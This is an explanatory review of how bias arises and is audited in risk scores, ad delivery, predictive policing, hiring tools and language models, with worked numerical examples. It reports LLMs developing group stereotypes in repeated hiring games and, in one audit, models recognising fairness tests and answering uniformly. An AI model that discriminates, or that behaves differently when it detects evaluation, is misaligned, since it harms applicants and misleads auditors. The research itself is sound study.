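A model can still penalise a group after developers delete the group variable. Suppose a company trains a model on supervisors' ratings, and the supervisors give members of group B 3 points less than equally good members of group A. Employees live in two postcodes with equal populations, and group B makes up 80% of the first and 20% of the second. If the developers delete group but keep postcode, the model learns the average penalty in each postcode, which is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points in the first and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 in the second. Its predictions are then 1.08 points lower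 on average for group B than for group A, so 36% of the original penalty remains.

That share is the square of 0.6, the correlation between postcode and group. Each extra feature that helps predict group membership raises the share, and if the features predicted it perfectly, deletion would change nothing. In this example, deletion also harms people who were not harmed before, since members of group A who live in the first postcode now lose 2.4 points too.

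Leaving out a variable can even harm the group the omission was meant to protect. Jung and colleagues cite research in which women reoffended less often than men with similar criminal records. Suppose that among defendants with a certain record, 50% of men and 30% of women reoffend, and 80% of these defendants are men. A model that leaves out sex predicts a 46% risk for everyone, which understates the men's risk by 4 percentage points and overstates the women's by 16. A court that detains anyone with a predicted risk above 40% would detain all these women, although their actual risk is 30%. Leaving out an informative variable can also make the noise in predictions more unequal between groups.

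Whether to delete an attribute therefore depends on why it predicts the label. If supervisors are prejudiced, a model that includes group will reproduce the whole penalty. But if women actually reoffend less, a model needs a defendant's sex as an input to predict her risk accurately. The training data alone may not be enough to tell these cases apart. For example, police might arrest women less often than men for the same offences, in which case part of the 20-point gap would be an error in the label.

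### When an extra variable makes decisions worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that when there is label bias, adding a variable to a model can improve predictions of the label but worsen predictions of the outcome that matters. Many developers believe that a model should have as much data as possible because training will ignore anything useless. The paper shows that this is sound when errors in the label are random.

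The main example is policing. Suppose half the people in each of two districts are persistent offenders, who commit one offence every year. The rest have a 50% chance of committing one in any year. Police catch 80% of offenders in one district and 20% in the other. The table describes people with exactly one arrest in the past two years.

| | Heavily policed district | Lightly policed district |
|---|---|---|
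| Persistent offenders | 40% | 64% |
| Will offend next year | 70% | 82% |
| Police will arrest next year | 56% | 16% |

In the heavily policed district, police would probably have caught a persistent offender twice, so a single arrest suggests that the person offends less. In the other district, someone with one arrest may have committed many offences. A model that predicts arrests from past arrests and district will rate residents of the heavily policed district as much higher risk, although they are less likely to offend. If the district were left out, the model would give everyone in the table the same score, which is closer to the truth.

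The general rule is that developers should leave out a variable if, among people who are alike in the other features, it is positively related to the label and negatively related to the true outcome, or the reverse. They should also leave it out if it predicts the label but has no relation to the true outcome. The proof covers a single extra variable that enters the prediction linearly, and it rests on a more general equation:

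change in error = V − 2C

The error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the true outcome. V is the amount by which the extra variable reduces the squared error in predicting the label. C is the covariance between the new prediction and the true outcome among people who are alike in the other features, so it is positive if people with higher predictions tend to have higher outcomes. The equation implies that adding the variable raises the error whenever C is less than half of V. This is always the case when C is zero or negative, but it can also happen when C is positive.

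Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried this on 25,918 felony cases from a large US county. Nobody knows which defendants went on to commit crimes that the police missed, so the researchers simulated the true offences under different assumptions. Adding the district made predictions of offending worse when they assumed that, among defendants of the same age and with the same number of past arrests, those arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend. It improved the predictions when they assumed that those defendants were more likely to offend, by a large enough margin. The simulations don't show which assumption is true of that county.

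Their medical test is stronger because the data included a measure of health. They used the synthetic patient records that Obermeyer's team had released and trained two models to predict medical costs. One used 150 variables, including race, sex, age and past costs, while the other used only the 128 that described current health. They then counted how many of the patients with the highest predicted costs had at least three chronic diseases the following year. For every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more of these high-need patients, and also more Black patients.

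The comparison removed 22 variables at once, so it can't show how much race, age or past costs each contributed. Removing variables is a second-best remedy. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend collecting the true outcome where possible, even for a small sample of people. Developers could use that data to check whether a variable helps.

### Audits that control for too much

An auditor worried about omitted variables may control for every recorded variable, which can hide discrimination. Jung and colleagues illustrate the problem with a case that shaped US law. In 1955, the Duke Power Company began requiring a high-school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black workers. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance and ruled the policy unlawful, regardless of the company's motive.

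Suppose 60% of a company's white workers and 20% of its Black workers have diplomas, and the company promotes everyone who has one and no one else. The promotion rates differ by 40 percentage points, but there is no racial gap among workers with diplomas or among workers without them. An audit that controls for diplomas will find no racial disparity, because it has adjusted away the effect of the rule under investigation. An audit of redlining that controls for neighbourhood would fail in the same way. The legal scholar Ian Ayres named this mistake included-variable bias.

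Some suspicious variables may be relevant to the decision, so leaving them all out is no solution. The economist Gary Becker's outcome test avoids the need to choose controls by comparing the results of decisions. If Black borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the bank may have held Black applicants to a higher standard.

This test can mislead too. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying. White applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance, and Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. The bank applies the same rule to everyone, but its white borrowers repay 95% of the time and its Black borrowers 99%, so it appears to hold Black applicants to a higher standard.

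Jung and colleagues propose a method that they call risk-adjusted regression. It has three steps:

1. Use all the available information, including race and possible proxies for it, to estimate each person's risk or qualification.
2. Compare how often the decision-maker chose a given action for members of different groups with the same estimated risk, controlling for nothing else.
3. Calculate how strongly an unmeasured variable would have to affect the result to change the conclusion, which is a form of sensitivity analysis.

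The second step fits this equation:

log odds of the action = θ + g(risk)

The function g lets the decision depend flexibly on risk. θ is zero for the comparison group, and for any other group it measures the difference in treatment at equal risk. For example, if θ is 0.4 for a group, the odds that police search a member of that group are about 1.5 times the odds for an equally risky member of the comparison group.

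In the diploma example, the first step would show that workers with and without diplomas do the job equally well, so having a diploma would not change anyone's estimated qualification. The 40-point gap would remain in the second step. If diplomas did predict performance, they would affect the estimate, but only to the extent that they predicted it.

The researchers applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people for weapons more often than white people with the same estimated risk of carrying one. An ordinary regression that controlled for all the recorded variables showed substantially smaller disparities, so an auditor using it would have understated the problem. The disparities remained when the researchers allowed search policies to vary by location, and they appeared robust to substantial unmeasured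 confounding.

The method requires a clear and accurately recorded aim, such as finding weapons. Its first step is itself a kitchen-sink model, so if it is trained on a biased label such as arrests, it could overstate the risk of people in heavily policed districts and make unequal treatment look justified. Selective labels are also a problem, because police learn who is carrying a weapon mainly by searching people.

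### How large are the errors in an audit?

*Dissecting Causal Biases* (Binkytė, Zhioua and Turki, 2023) derives formulas for the error that each kind of mistake adds to measured discrimination. The table gives three of them for linear relationships, with every variable rescaled to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. As before, b is the true effect of group on the outcome, c the effect of a confounder on the outcome, and f the strength of the link between the confounder and group.

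| Mistake | Error in the measured effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a confounder | c × f | 0.25 if c and f are both 0.5 |
| Replacing the confounder with a proxy whose correlation with it is r | c × f × (1 − r²)/(1 − r²f²) | 0.11 if r is also 0.8 |
| Controlling for a variable that both group and outcome affect | −h(1 − b²)(g + bh)/(1 − (g + bh)²) | −0.33 if b is 0 and g and h are both 0.5 |

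The first formula is again the omitted-variable formula. For yes-or-no variables and groups of equal size, the paper's result also reduces to a familiar form: the difference in how common the characteristic is in the two groups, multiplied by its average effect. The error can be zero even when a confounder has large effects, if those effects are equal and opposite in the two groups.

The second formula shows that an imperfect proxy may leave much of the error in place. In the example, even a correlation of 0.8 removes only 57% of it. An audit that uses postcode to control for wealth may therefore leave much of the influence of wealth in its estimate of discrimination.

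In the third formula, g is the effect of group on the extra variable, and h is the effect of the outcome on it. The paper's example is an audit of hiring that uses trade union records. Suppose being liberal and getting the job each make a person more likely to join a union. Many liberals in the records joined because of their politics, whether or not they were hired, while conservatives more often joined because they got the job. The records will therefore appear to show discrimination against liberals even if employers ignore politics. If the outcome has no effect on who is in the records, h is zero and the error disappears.

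A fourth formula covers two protected attributes that interact. Suppose an employer hires 50% of conservative men, liberal men and conservative women, but only 20% of liberal women. If half the applicants in each political group are women, the measured effect of being liberal is −15 points. That average is correct, but the effect is zero for men and −30 points for women. Under the formula, the average effect differs from the effect on men by the share of women multiplied by the interaction, or 0.5 × (−30) = −15 points.

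Binkytė and colleagues also calculated some of these errors in common fairness benchmark datasets. Single confounders made little difference, but in Dutch census data, several together could account for the whole measured disparity. Controlling for variables that the researchers believed were affected by both group and outcome sometimes reversed the result, making the advantaged group appear to suffer discrimination.

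These results depend on the accuracy of the causal graphs behind them, many of which came from software that infers causal links from data. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot vouch for the graphs. In the COMPAS data, for example, they classify age as a variable affected by both race and reoffending, but reoffending cannot change anyone's age, and their own graph marks age as a possible confounder. An auditor who accepted that classification would not adjust for age and would count differences due to age as racial discrimination.

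## Which disparities arise from design and use, not from training data?

Some disparities would remain even if the training data were complete and accurate. Developers may have designed the system to minimise a cost that is higher for one group. The system may keep learning from the results of its own decisions after its release. Users may also turn its scores into decisions in a way that repeatedly shuts out one group or the same individuals.

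### A job advertisement that cost more to show to women

*Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019) tested how Facebook delivered an advertisement for careers in science, technology, engineering and maths. The researchers targeted men and women aged 18 to 65 in 191 countries and made sure at least 5,000 people in each country saw the advertisement, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Algorithms overview presentation Fall 2017* (2017). Men saw it 20% more often than women.

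Lambrecht and Tucker checked several explanations. Women who saw the advertisement were more likely than men to click, so the algorithm was not favouring men to maximise clicks. Women were not scarcer on the platform either. The researchers also considered whether the algorithm had learned from data that reflected discrimination against women in some countries. They concluded that the cause was price. The Lazaridis Institute notes in its summary of the study that advertisers prize younger women, especially those aged 25 to 34, so showing them advertisements costs more.

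Platforms sell each ad view in an automatic auction, and the winner depends partly on how much each advertiser bids. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women are online, and an employer bids 2 cents to show each of them an ad for an engineering job. Other advertisers bid less than that for 600 of the men but only 500 of the women, because more companies want to reach women. The employer's ad then reaches 20% more men than women, although suitability for engineering plays no part in the auction.

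On Facebook, the price difference was a fraction of a cent, with clicks from both sexes costing about 12 cents, according to Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*. Marginal Revolution's *They modeled this* (2021) quotes the magazine's figures for other platforms. On Google, $181 bought about 38,000 views by men and 29,000 by women. On Instagram, reaching a woman cost $1.74 and reaching a man cost 95 cents. On Twitter, a thousand views cost roughly 70 cents for women and 60 cents for men, yet more women (66,000) than men (52,000) saw the advertisement. A higher price therefore doesn't always mean a smaller audience, because audience size also depends on how the platform spends the budget.

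Better data on women's interest in science careers would not have closed the gap on Facebook, because women there were already a more interested audience than men. Publishing the algorithm might not have helped much either, because it would have shown an instruction to keep costs down but not the other advertisers' bids that set the prices. The Technology Policy Institute's slides therefore report little support for algorithmic transparency as a solution.

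*Discrimination through optimization* (2019) separated the advertiser's choice of audience from the platform's by running Facebook advertisements with inclusive targeting and varying their budget or content. Every group was eligible to see the advertisements, so any skew caused by these changes had to arise in delivery. Both budget and content had a significant effect on who saw them. A small budget may run out on the cheapest views, which would favour whichever group costs less to reach. Content matters because Facebook predicts how relevant each advertisement is to different groups of users. Those predictions presumably come from data on past behaviour, so price alone does not explain this part of the skew.

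### Hiring decisions that create a stereotype

A system that learns from its own decisions can develop a bias that was absent from its training data. In *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, Bai, Griffiths and Fiske first showed this in people. Participants recommended applicants for jobs in an invented city, each time choosing among members of four invented groups. They earned a point whenever the person they chose did well. They did not know that every applicant had the same 90% chance of success in every job.

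In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the same task to 16 language models from six companies. Each game had 40 rounds and 20 jobs, grouped into four classes by how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Doctors, for example, rank high on both and janitors low on both. The team ran 30 games for each combination of model and prompt.

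To measure how far a decision-maker sorted the groups into different kinds of job, the researchers used this score:

sorting score = 2 − average over groups of H, where H = −(sum over job classes of p × log₂ p)

Here p is the share of a group's hires that went to a given class of job. If a group's hires are spread evenly over the four classes, H is 2 and the group's score is 0. The score is 1 if the hires are split equally between two classes, and 2 if they are all in one class.

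| Decision-maker | Sorting score |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning before each answer | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above zero because, with only 40 hires, chance alone usually produces some imbalance. Within each model family, newer and larger models sorted more, although they did better on a standard test of social bias that uses single questions. The newest models in the experiment date from 2025.

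The proposed cause is too little exploration. Suppose a model hires a Tufa as its first doctor and the hire succeeds, as nine out of ten do in either group. That success favours choosing a Tufa next time, and for similar jobs such as vet. If an Aima doctor fails, the model may stop choosing Aima doctors. As in the selective labels problem, it gets results only for the people it hires, so it would then get no data to show that the failure was bad luck. Sorting doesn't lower the model's 90% success rate, so the mistake doesn't show up in its results. Bai and colleagues showed with simulated decision-makers that even a sensible strategy for maximising success produces this pattern. When their participants instead watched a mayor make random choices, the effect disappeared.

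Wu and colleagues also checked whether the sorting came from stereotypes learned in training. The jobs each invented group ended up in mostly differed between games, which suggests that the models formed the pattern during the game. When the team replaced the invented groups with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants and used jobs that people associate with each, two models sorted applicants by group about as strongly as before. But the pattern was much more consistent between games, which points to stereotypes from training.

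In another check, the models filled single vacancies with no earlier results to learn from. Combining 400 of these choices for each model and prompt gave sorting scores of 0.03 to 0.23. The researchers compared these with the random score of 0.25 and concluded that the models had no initial preferences. But 0.25 is the random score for 40 choices, and for 400 it would be close to zero, so some models may have started with a mild preference. The most likely is Claude Sonnet 4 when answering directly, which had the highest score in this check and the most consistent pattern between games. For most of the others, a test that swapped group names in a single prompt would have found little.

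Results from several versions of the game support the exploration account. When only 10% of hires succeeded, GPT-4o's assignments were close to random, presumably because repeated failures led it to try other groups. When the success rates were set to GPT-4o's own estimates of realistic rates for each job, from 6% to 87%, its score rose to between 0.60 and 0.82. In another version, each group had a real advantage in one class of job. After playing it, two models named the best group for a job only 26% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, and doubling the number of rounds did not help.

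The most effective change was a bonus for variety, which shrank each time the model hired from the same group for the same class of job. Nearly every model except Gemini then sorted the groups less than random assignment would. This result is weaker evidence about the cause, since the bonus directly rewarded what the score measures. The bonus can also lower the number of good hires if groups really do differ in their success at certain jobs. Asking the models to be fair worked less well than the bonus.

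It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to real hiring, where employers may wait months to learn how well someone performs and know far more about applicants than their group. In a version about resettling refugees, giving the models each person's age and education lowered the sorting score by an average of 0.70. Results from such games can also depend heavily on the rules. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) had language-model agents in two arbitrarily named groups share out points. It attributes much of the apparent favouritism to agents being able to give points without losing any of their own. When agents had to give up their own points, the group label alone produced a bias of only about 2 points out of 10.

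### Patrols that follow their own records

Predictive policing programs use crime records to forecast where crime will happen. Police send patrols to those places and add the crimes they find to the records used for the next forecast.

Suppose a city has two districts, North and South, with equal amounts of crime, and each patrol records one crime wherever it goes. By chance, the records start with 60 crimes in North and 40 in South. Every month, the police send all 100 patrols to the district with more recorded crime.

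| | Recorded in North | Recorded in South | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After 1 month | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| After 2 months | 260 | 40 | 87% |
| After 3 months | 360 | 40 | 90% |

Every crime in the table took place, but North now appears in the records to have nine times as much crime as South. A less extreme rule would divide the patrols in proportion to recorded crime. Police would then send 60 patrols to North and 40 to South, and record 60 more crimes in North and 40 more in South. North's share of recorded crime would stay at 60%, so the accidental difference would persist without growing.

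*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and Neville, 2017) uses a mathematical model to prove why such loops occur and links their severity to the difference in crime rates between areas. In the example, suppose a patrol now finds 1.2 crimes in North and 0.8 in South, so that North really has 60% of the crime. Even under the proportional rule, North's share of the records will rise gradually towards 100%, because North gets more patrols and each finds more crimes.

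Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they do not depend on where patrols go. If residents report another 60 crimes a month in North and 40 in South, North's share settles at about 69%, which is closer to the true share but still too high. Ensign and colleagues found that reported crimes can reduce the runaway effect but cannot remove it on their own.

Their solution changes only the data that goes into the program. A simple correction of this kind is to divide the number of crimes that patrols find in each district by the number of patrols sent there. In the example, this gives the correct values of 1.2 for North and 0.8 for South. It works only if the police keep sending some patrols to both districts, much as a hiring system has to keep trying applicants from every group.

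The feedback loop matters for racial disparities because the records it starts from are rarely neutral. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) cites research by Kristian Lum and William Isaac finding that PredPol, a popular predictive policing program, marked predominantly Black neighbourhoods as crime hot spots. Arrests there can then serve as evidence for sending more police.

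### One cut-off for two groups

Most scores lead to a decision only when somebody chooses a cut-off, and that choice can change a disparity without any change to the model. Suppose a hiring tool estimates each applicant's chance of doing a job well, and its estimates are accurate for both groups. Each group has 1,000 applicants:

| Chance of doing the job well | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 300 | 200 |
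| 60% | 400 | 400 |
| 40% | 300 | 400 |

An employer with many vacancies might accept everyone above 50%, while one with few might require 70%.

| Cut-off | Accepted, A | Accepted, B | B's rate divided by A's | Good workers rejected, A | Good workers rejected, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 60% | 0.86 | 20% | 29% |
| 70% | 30% | 20% | 0.67 | 60% | 71% |

US regulators use a "four-fifths rule", under which a selection process may call for investigation if one group's acceptance rate is less than 80% of the highest group's and the difference is statistically significant. The tool in the example meets the 80% threshold with the lower cut-off but not with the higher one. A higher cut-off makes the result depend more on the few people with the highest scores, where a modest difference between groups has the largest relative effect.

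Groups with the same average score can also fare differently. Suppose groups A and B both average 50 points and their scores follow a bell curve, but the standard deviation is 15 in A and 10 in B. A cut-off of 70 accepts about 9% of A and 2% of B, while a cut-off of 30 accepts 91% of A and 98% of B. An employer therefore cannot rely on an audit done at a different cut-off.

### One screening tool for many employers

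Many employers buy their screening software from the same few vendors, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed that systems with shared components will more often fail the same people. Suppose 1,000 capable applicants each apply to three employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them. If the employers' mistakes are independent, all three will reject about 8 people. If they use the same tool, all three will reject the same 200. There are 600 wrongful rejections in both cases, so checking each employer separately would not reveal the difference.

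A hiring tool shared by many employers may be more accurate than any employer's own judgement, but an employer that uses its own ranking gives applicants whom the shared tool has misjudged another chance. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) studies this trade-off with a model in which firms choose between an accurate ranking that other firms also use and a less accurate ranking of their own.

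*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) tested these ideas on real decisions, using records from the vendor pymetrics of about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in pymetrics's database. The study counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation and anything lower as a rejection.

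Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But US guidelines apply the rule to each job. When Bommasani and colleagues did the same, 10.6% of positions failed it for Black applicants and 5.3% for Asian applicants. The totals hid these gaps, unlike at Berkeley, where a gap in the total mostly vanished within departments. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, Stanford HAI's article on the study, explains that if a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, the two patterns can cancel out.

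The positions that failed the rule received 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people. If the models had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most favoured group, about 41,000 more applications would have gone forward. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, so the true number is probably higher.

Stanford University (2026) reports that the researchers do not yet know why the tools are biased. The models did not use race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each one. The cut-off may contribute, but the study did not vary it. The training data could also be the cause, since each model learns to favour people who resemble a client's existing staff.

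The evidence on repeated rejection is easier to connect to the shared vendor. On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications. If those decisions were independent, only about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four, and about 1 in 6,000 of those who applied to ten would be rejected from all ten. The observed rates were 10% and 4%. The researchers' own comparison, which used each position's actual rejection rate, also found significantly more repeated rejection than chance would produce.

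Two features of the system make this likely. Some employers used the same model, although few applicants encountered it twice. More often the models differed, but pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so similar models repeatedly scored the same person on the same results.

However, weak applicants would also be rejected repeatedly if every employer judged them separately and well. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality. They compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies, where repeated rejection was no more common than expected by chance. But that experiment deliberately used equally appealing applications, so it had no weak applicants for several employers to reject. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the repeated rejection at pymetrics comes from sharing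 a vendor and how much from real differences between applicants.

A simulation suggests that applicants can lower their risk of being rejected everywhere by applying to more positions. The researchers had pymetrics score 939 applicants with each of 495 models, and every applicant passed at least 52. When the simulated applicants chose among positions connected to their real applications by shared applicants, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Avoiding total rejection here means getting at least one recommendation, which only puts an application in front of a recruiter.

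## How are sources of bias traced in language and image models?

A risk score like COMPAS has a fixed list of inputs, so an auditor can at least examine which of them carry information about race. A language model instead takes in whatever text people give it, and it can infer a person's likely sex or ethnicity from a name, a college or phrasing. Its training data may contain trillions of words, and most companies keep that data secret.

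Training also has several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In fine-tuning, developers train it on examples of good answers to instructions. Then they usually train it further to give answers that people, or another model, rate more highly. A disparity can enter at any stage, and a later stage can hide, strengthen or reverse it. A disparity can also develop during use, as in the hiring games described above.

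### Swapping the name on an application

In the simplest causal test, a researcher writes a job application, changes only the applicant's name, and compares the model's answers. This requires no access to the training data. Economists have long tested human employers this way, including in the experiment with 83,000 fictional applications mentioned earlier.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied this design to 14 language models. They created four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real US job postings. Both candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They had each model act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to inviting each candidate to a phone interview.

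The gap between white-named and Black-named candidates comes only from pairs in which the two got different answers. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, answered yes for only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and for only the Black-named candidate in 443. The difference is 510 out of 24,024 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points. In the experiment with human employers, the gap was 1.6 points.

The researchers assigned the names themselves, so no confounder could link the names to the candidates' qualifications. Any systematic difference in the answers must be an effect of the names. The researchers can test the same candidate under different names, whereas an analyst of loan records can only estimate what would have happened to the same applicant in another group.

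However, the test identifies only the effect of the signal it changes. A name can suggest social class or foreign birth as well as race, and other signals of race may have different effects. The test also can't show at which stage of training the model learned its response, and two models with the same 2-point gap might have learned it at different stages.

### Why hiring audits disagree

Recent audits differ on which group language models favour, partly because they test different models. In the study by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 favoured white names and favoured men by 1.92 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Most of the later models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

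Gao and colleagues suggest that the later stages of training first overcorrected the bias from pretraining and then became more balanced. They did not test this explanation. Only one of their models, GPT-3.5, dates from 2023, so the apparent reversal over time depends heavily on it.

The bias a model shows also depends on its prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés with different names, along with one of four instructions not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, these instructions kept the gaps between groups close to zero. They then added Meta's name, location and published culture statement to the prompt. With this addition, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points, and the gap for a smaller open model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 points to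 11.

These effects were hard to predict. The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to explain their reasoning before answering, but came back when the prompt included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's statement was responsible, but removing it made little difference.

A third source of disagreement is the task. An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, using 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each request asked a model to rate an application from 1 to 5, make a yes-or-no decision, or rank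 four applications.

The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, Black-named applicants received ratings 0.047 points higher than white-named applicants, about half the advantage in the aid study. The hiring data ruled out a ranking penalty as large as the largest in the aid study, but the lending and triage data were too imprecise to rule one out.

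The design of the audit also affected the rankings. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 places, which was at least comparable to the largest effect of a name. When the four applications differed only in the names, the models always ranked them equally. But they did the same when only a hobby differed, and they usually identified such requests as tests of fairness. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on applications of varying quality, which disguised the comparison.

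The researchers also found a confounder in one of their checks. When they reworded the instructions, Black applicants seemed to do 0.32 points worse, but in that part of the data, the Black names happened to be on weaker applications. When they compared the same applications under both wordings, the difference shrank to 0.01.

The results of the two 2026 hiring studies differ less than their headlines suggest. Both point to little or no disadvantage for Black names, and most of the gaps Gao and colleagues found were around 1 point or less. They could detect such small gaps because they used thousands of job postings, while Vohra and Ravikiran used 12 base profiles for each type of decision. Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps when they added company context, which suggests that a good result with a bare prompt may not hold in an employer's actual system. None of these researchers has repeated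 the company-context test on the newest models.

An audit of group averages can also miss effects on individuals, for example when changing a name helps 50 candidates and harms 50 others equally. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries, varying the candidates' names. The facts stayed largely the same, but the evaluative language varied slightly with the name, mostly at the extremes. In a simulation where another model judged the summaries, these differences made decisions unstable without consistently favouring one group.

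### When the signal is a dialect

Researchers can also change the dialect of a message while keeping its meaning. Linguists developed this "matched-guise" test by asking people to judge recordings of speakers. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) paired each of 2,019 tweets in African American English with a version in standard American English. Three models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence, politeness and laziness.

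All three models generally rated the African American English versions worse. The gap in ratings for being articulate was 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations, a moderate effect. When the models rated both versions side by side, the gaps mostly widened, and DeepSeek-V3's grew by about half on average. Naming the dialects in the side-by-side test widened the gaps further for two of the models.

Llama 3.1 8B appears in both this study and the one by Gao and colleagues. It favoured Black names more strongly than any other model in the hiring audit, but it also rated African American English as less articulate. The tasks differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but an employer shouldn't assume that a model that favours Black names will treat Black applicants' writing fairly.

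The dialect test is less controlled than a name swap. The African American English tweets were originals, while paid annotators wrote the standard English versions, perhaps more carefully. Some of the gap could therefore come from comparing spontaneous messages with edited ones.

In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) extended this kind of test to judgements about housing and to two Nigerian varieties of English. They found that bias varied with both a dialect's racial associations and its prestige.

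Several stages of training could contribute to dialect bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that the filters developers use to clean pretraining data disproportionately remove African American English, leaving it in as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major datasets. It also cites evidence that reward models, which score answers during later training, often give higher scores to other varieties of English. These are plausible causes, but the findings don't show how much of a finished model's bias comes from each.

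### Separating pretraining from fine-tuning

Researchers can compare the influence of two training stages by varying each separately. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) call their version of this "cross-tuning" in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on two sets of instructions, Tulu-2 and Flan. They repeated every combination three times with different random settings, which produced 12 models.

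They then measured 32 biases in each model. Most were errors of reasoning, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. Results should be similar among models that shared fine-tuning data if the biases came from those data, or among models with the same pretrained base if the biases came from pretraining.

The pretrained model mattered more than the fine-tuning data. The researchers measured how well each grouping fitted the results, on a scale from −1 to 1. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028, and random grouping scored 0.014. Even at 0.104, the groups overlapped a great deal. The pattern also held in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

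The experiment can't show which part of pretraining was responsible, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in training text. Stereotyping was also only one of the many biases it measured, so its result may not apply to discrimination.

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, studied gender in an OLMo model, chosen because its developers had published its pretraining data, Dolma. In a sample of that data, only 28 of 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. Women appeared even less often in the pretrained model's output than in the data. After fine-tuning, the balance was closer to that of the real workforce, and after further training on preferred answers, the model over-represented women in most occupations.

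The preference data used in the later stages may explain the change, because the answers that the model learned to favour were more evenly balanced by gender than those it learned to avoid. But Thaler and colleagues did not change these data and retrain the model, so the link is only a correlation. They also prompted the pretrained model with unfinished sentences and the later versions with questions, which could account for some of the change.

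This finding and the cross-tuning result could both hold, despite their apparent conflict, if pretraining largely determines which jobs a model associates with each sex and later training shifts the overall share of women. Consistent with this, the fine-tuned models still wrote about women less often in traditionally male jobs than in other jobs. Neither study tested this explanation.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, followed a newer model, Olmo 3, through four stages. They studied arbitrary choices instead of discrimination, but their method could help with both. They asked for a choice 30 times in the same words, then placed the same question in 30 everyday situations. They multiplied two shares:

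depth = share of direct answers that give the favourite × share of answers in everyday situations that give the same favourite

When asked directly for a random popular butterfly, the fine-tuned model always chose the monarch. It also chose the monarch in 93% of the everyday situations, so this preference had a depth score of 1 × 0.93 = 0.93. When asked for a random number, it chose 42 in 73% of direct answers but in only 13% of everyday situations, for a score of 0.73 × 0.13 = 0.09. The researchers called a strong preference "deep" if it scored above 0.40 and "shallow" otherwise.

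| Stage of Olmo 3 | Questions with a deep bias | Questions with a shallow bias |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After fine-tuning | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After all later training | 12.6% | 38.9% |

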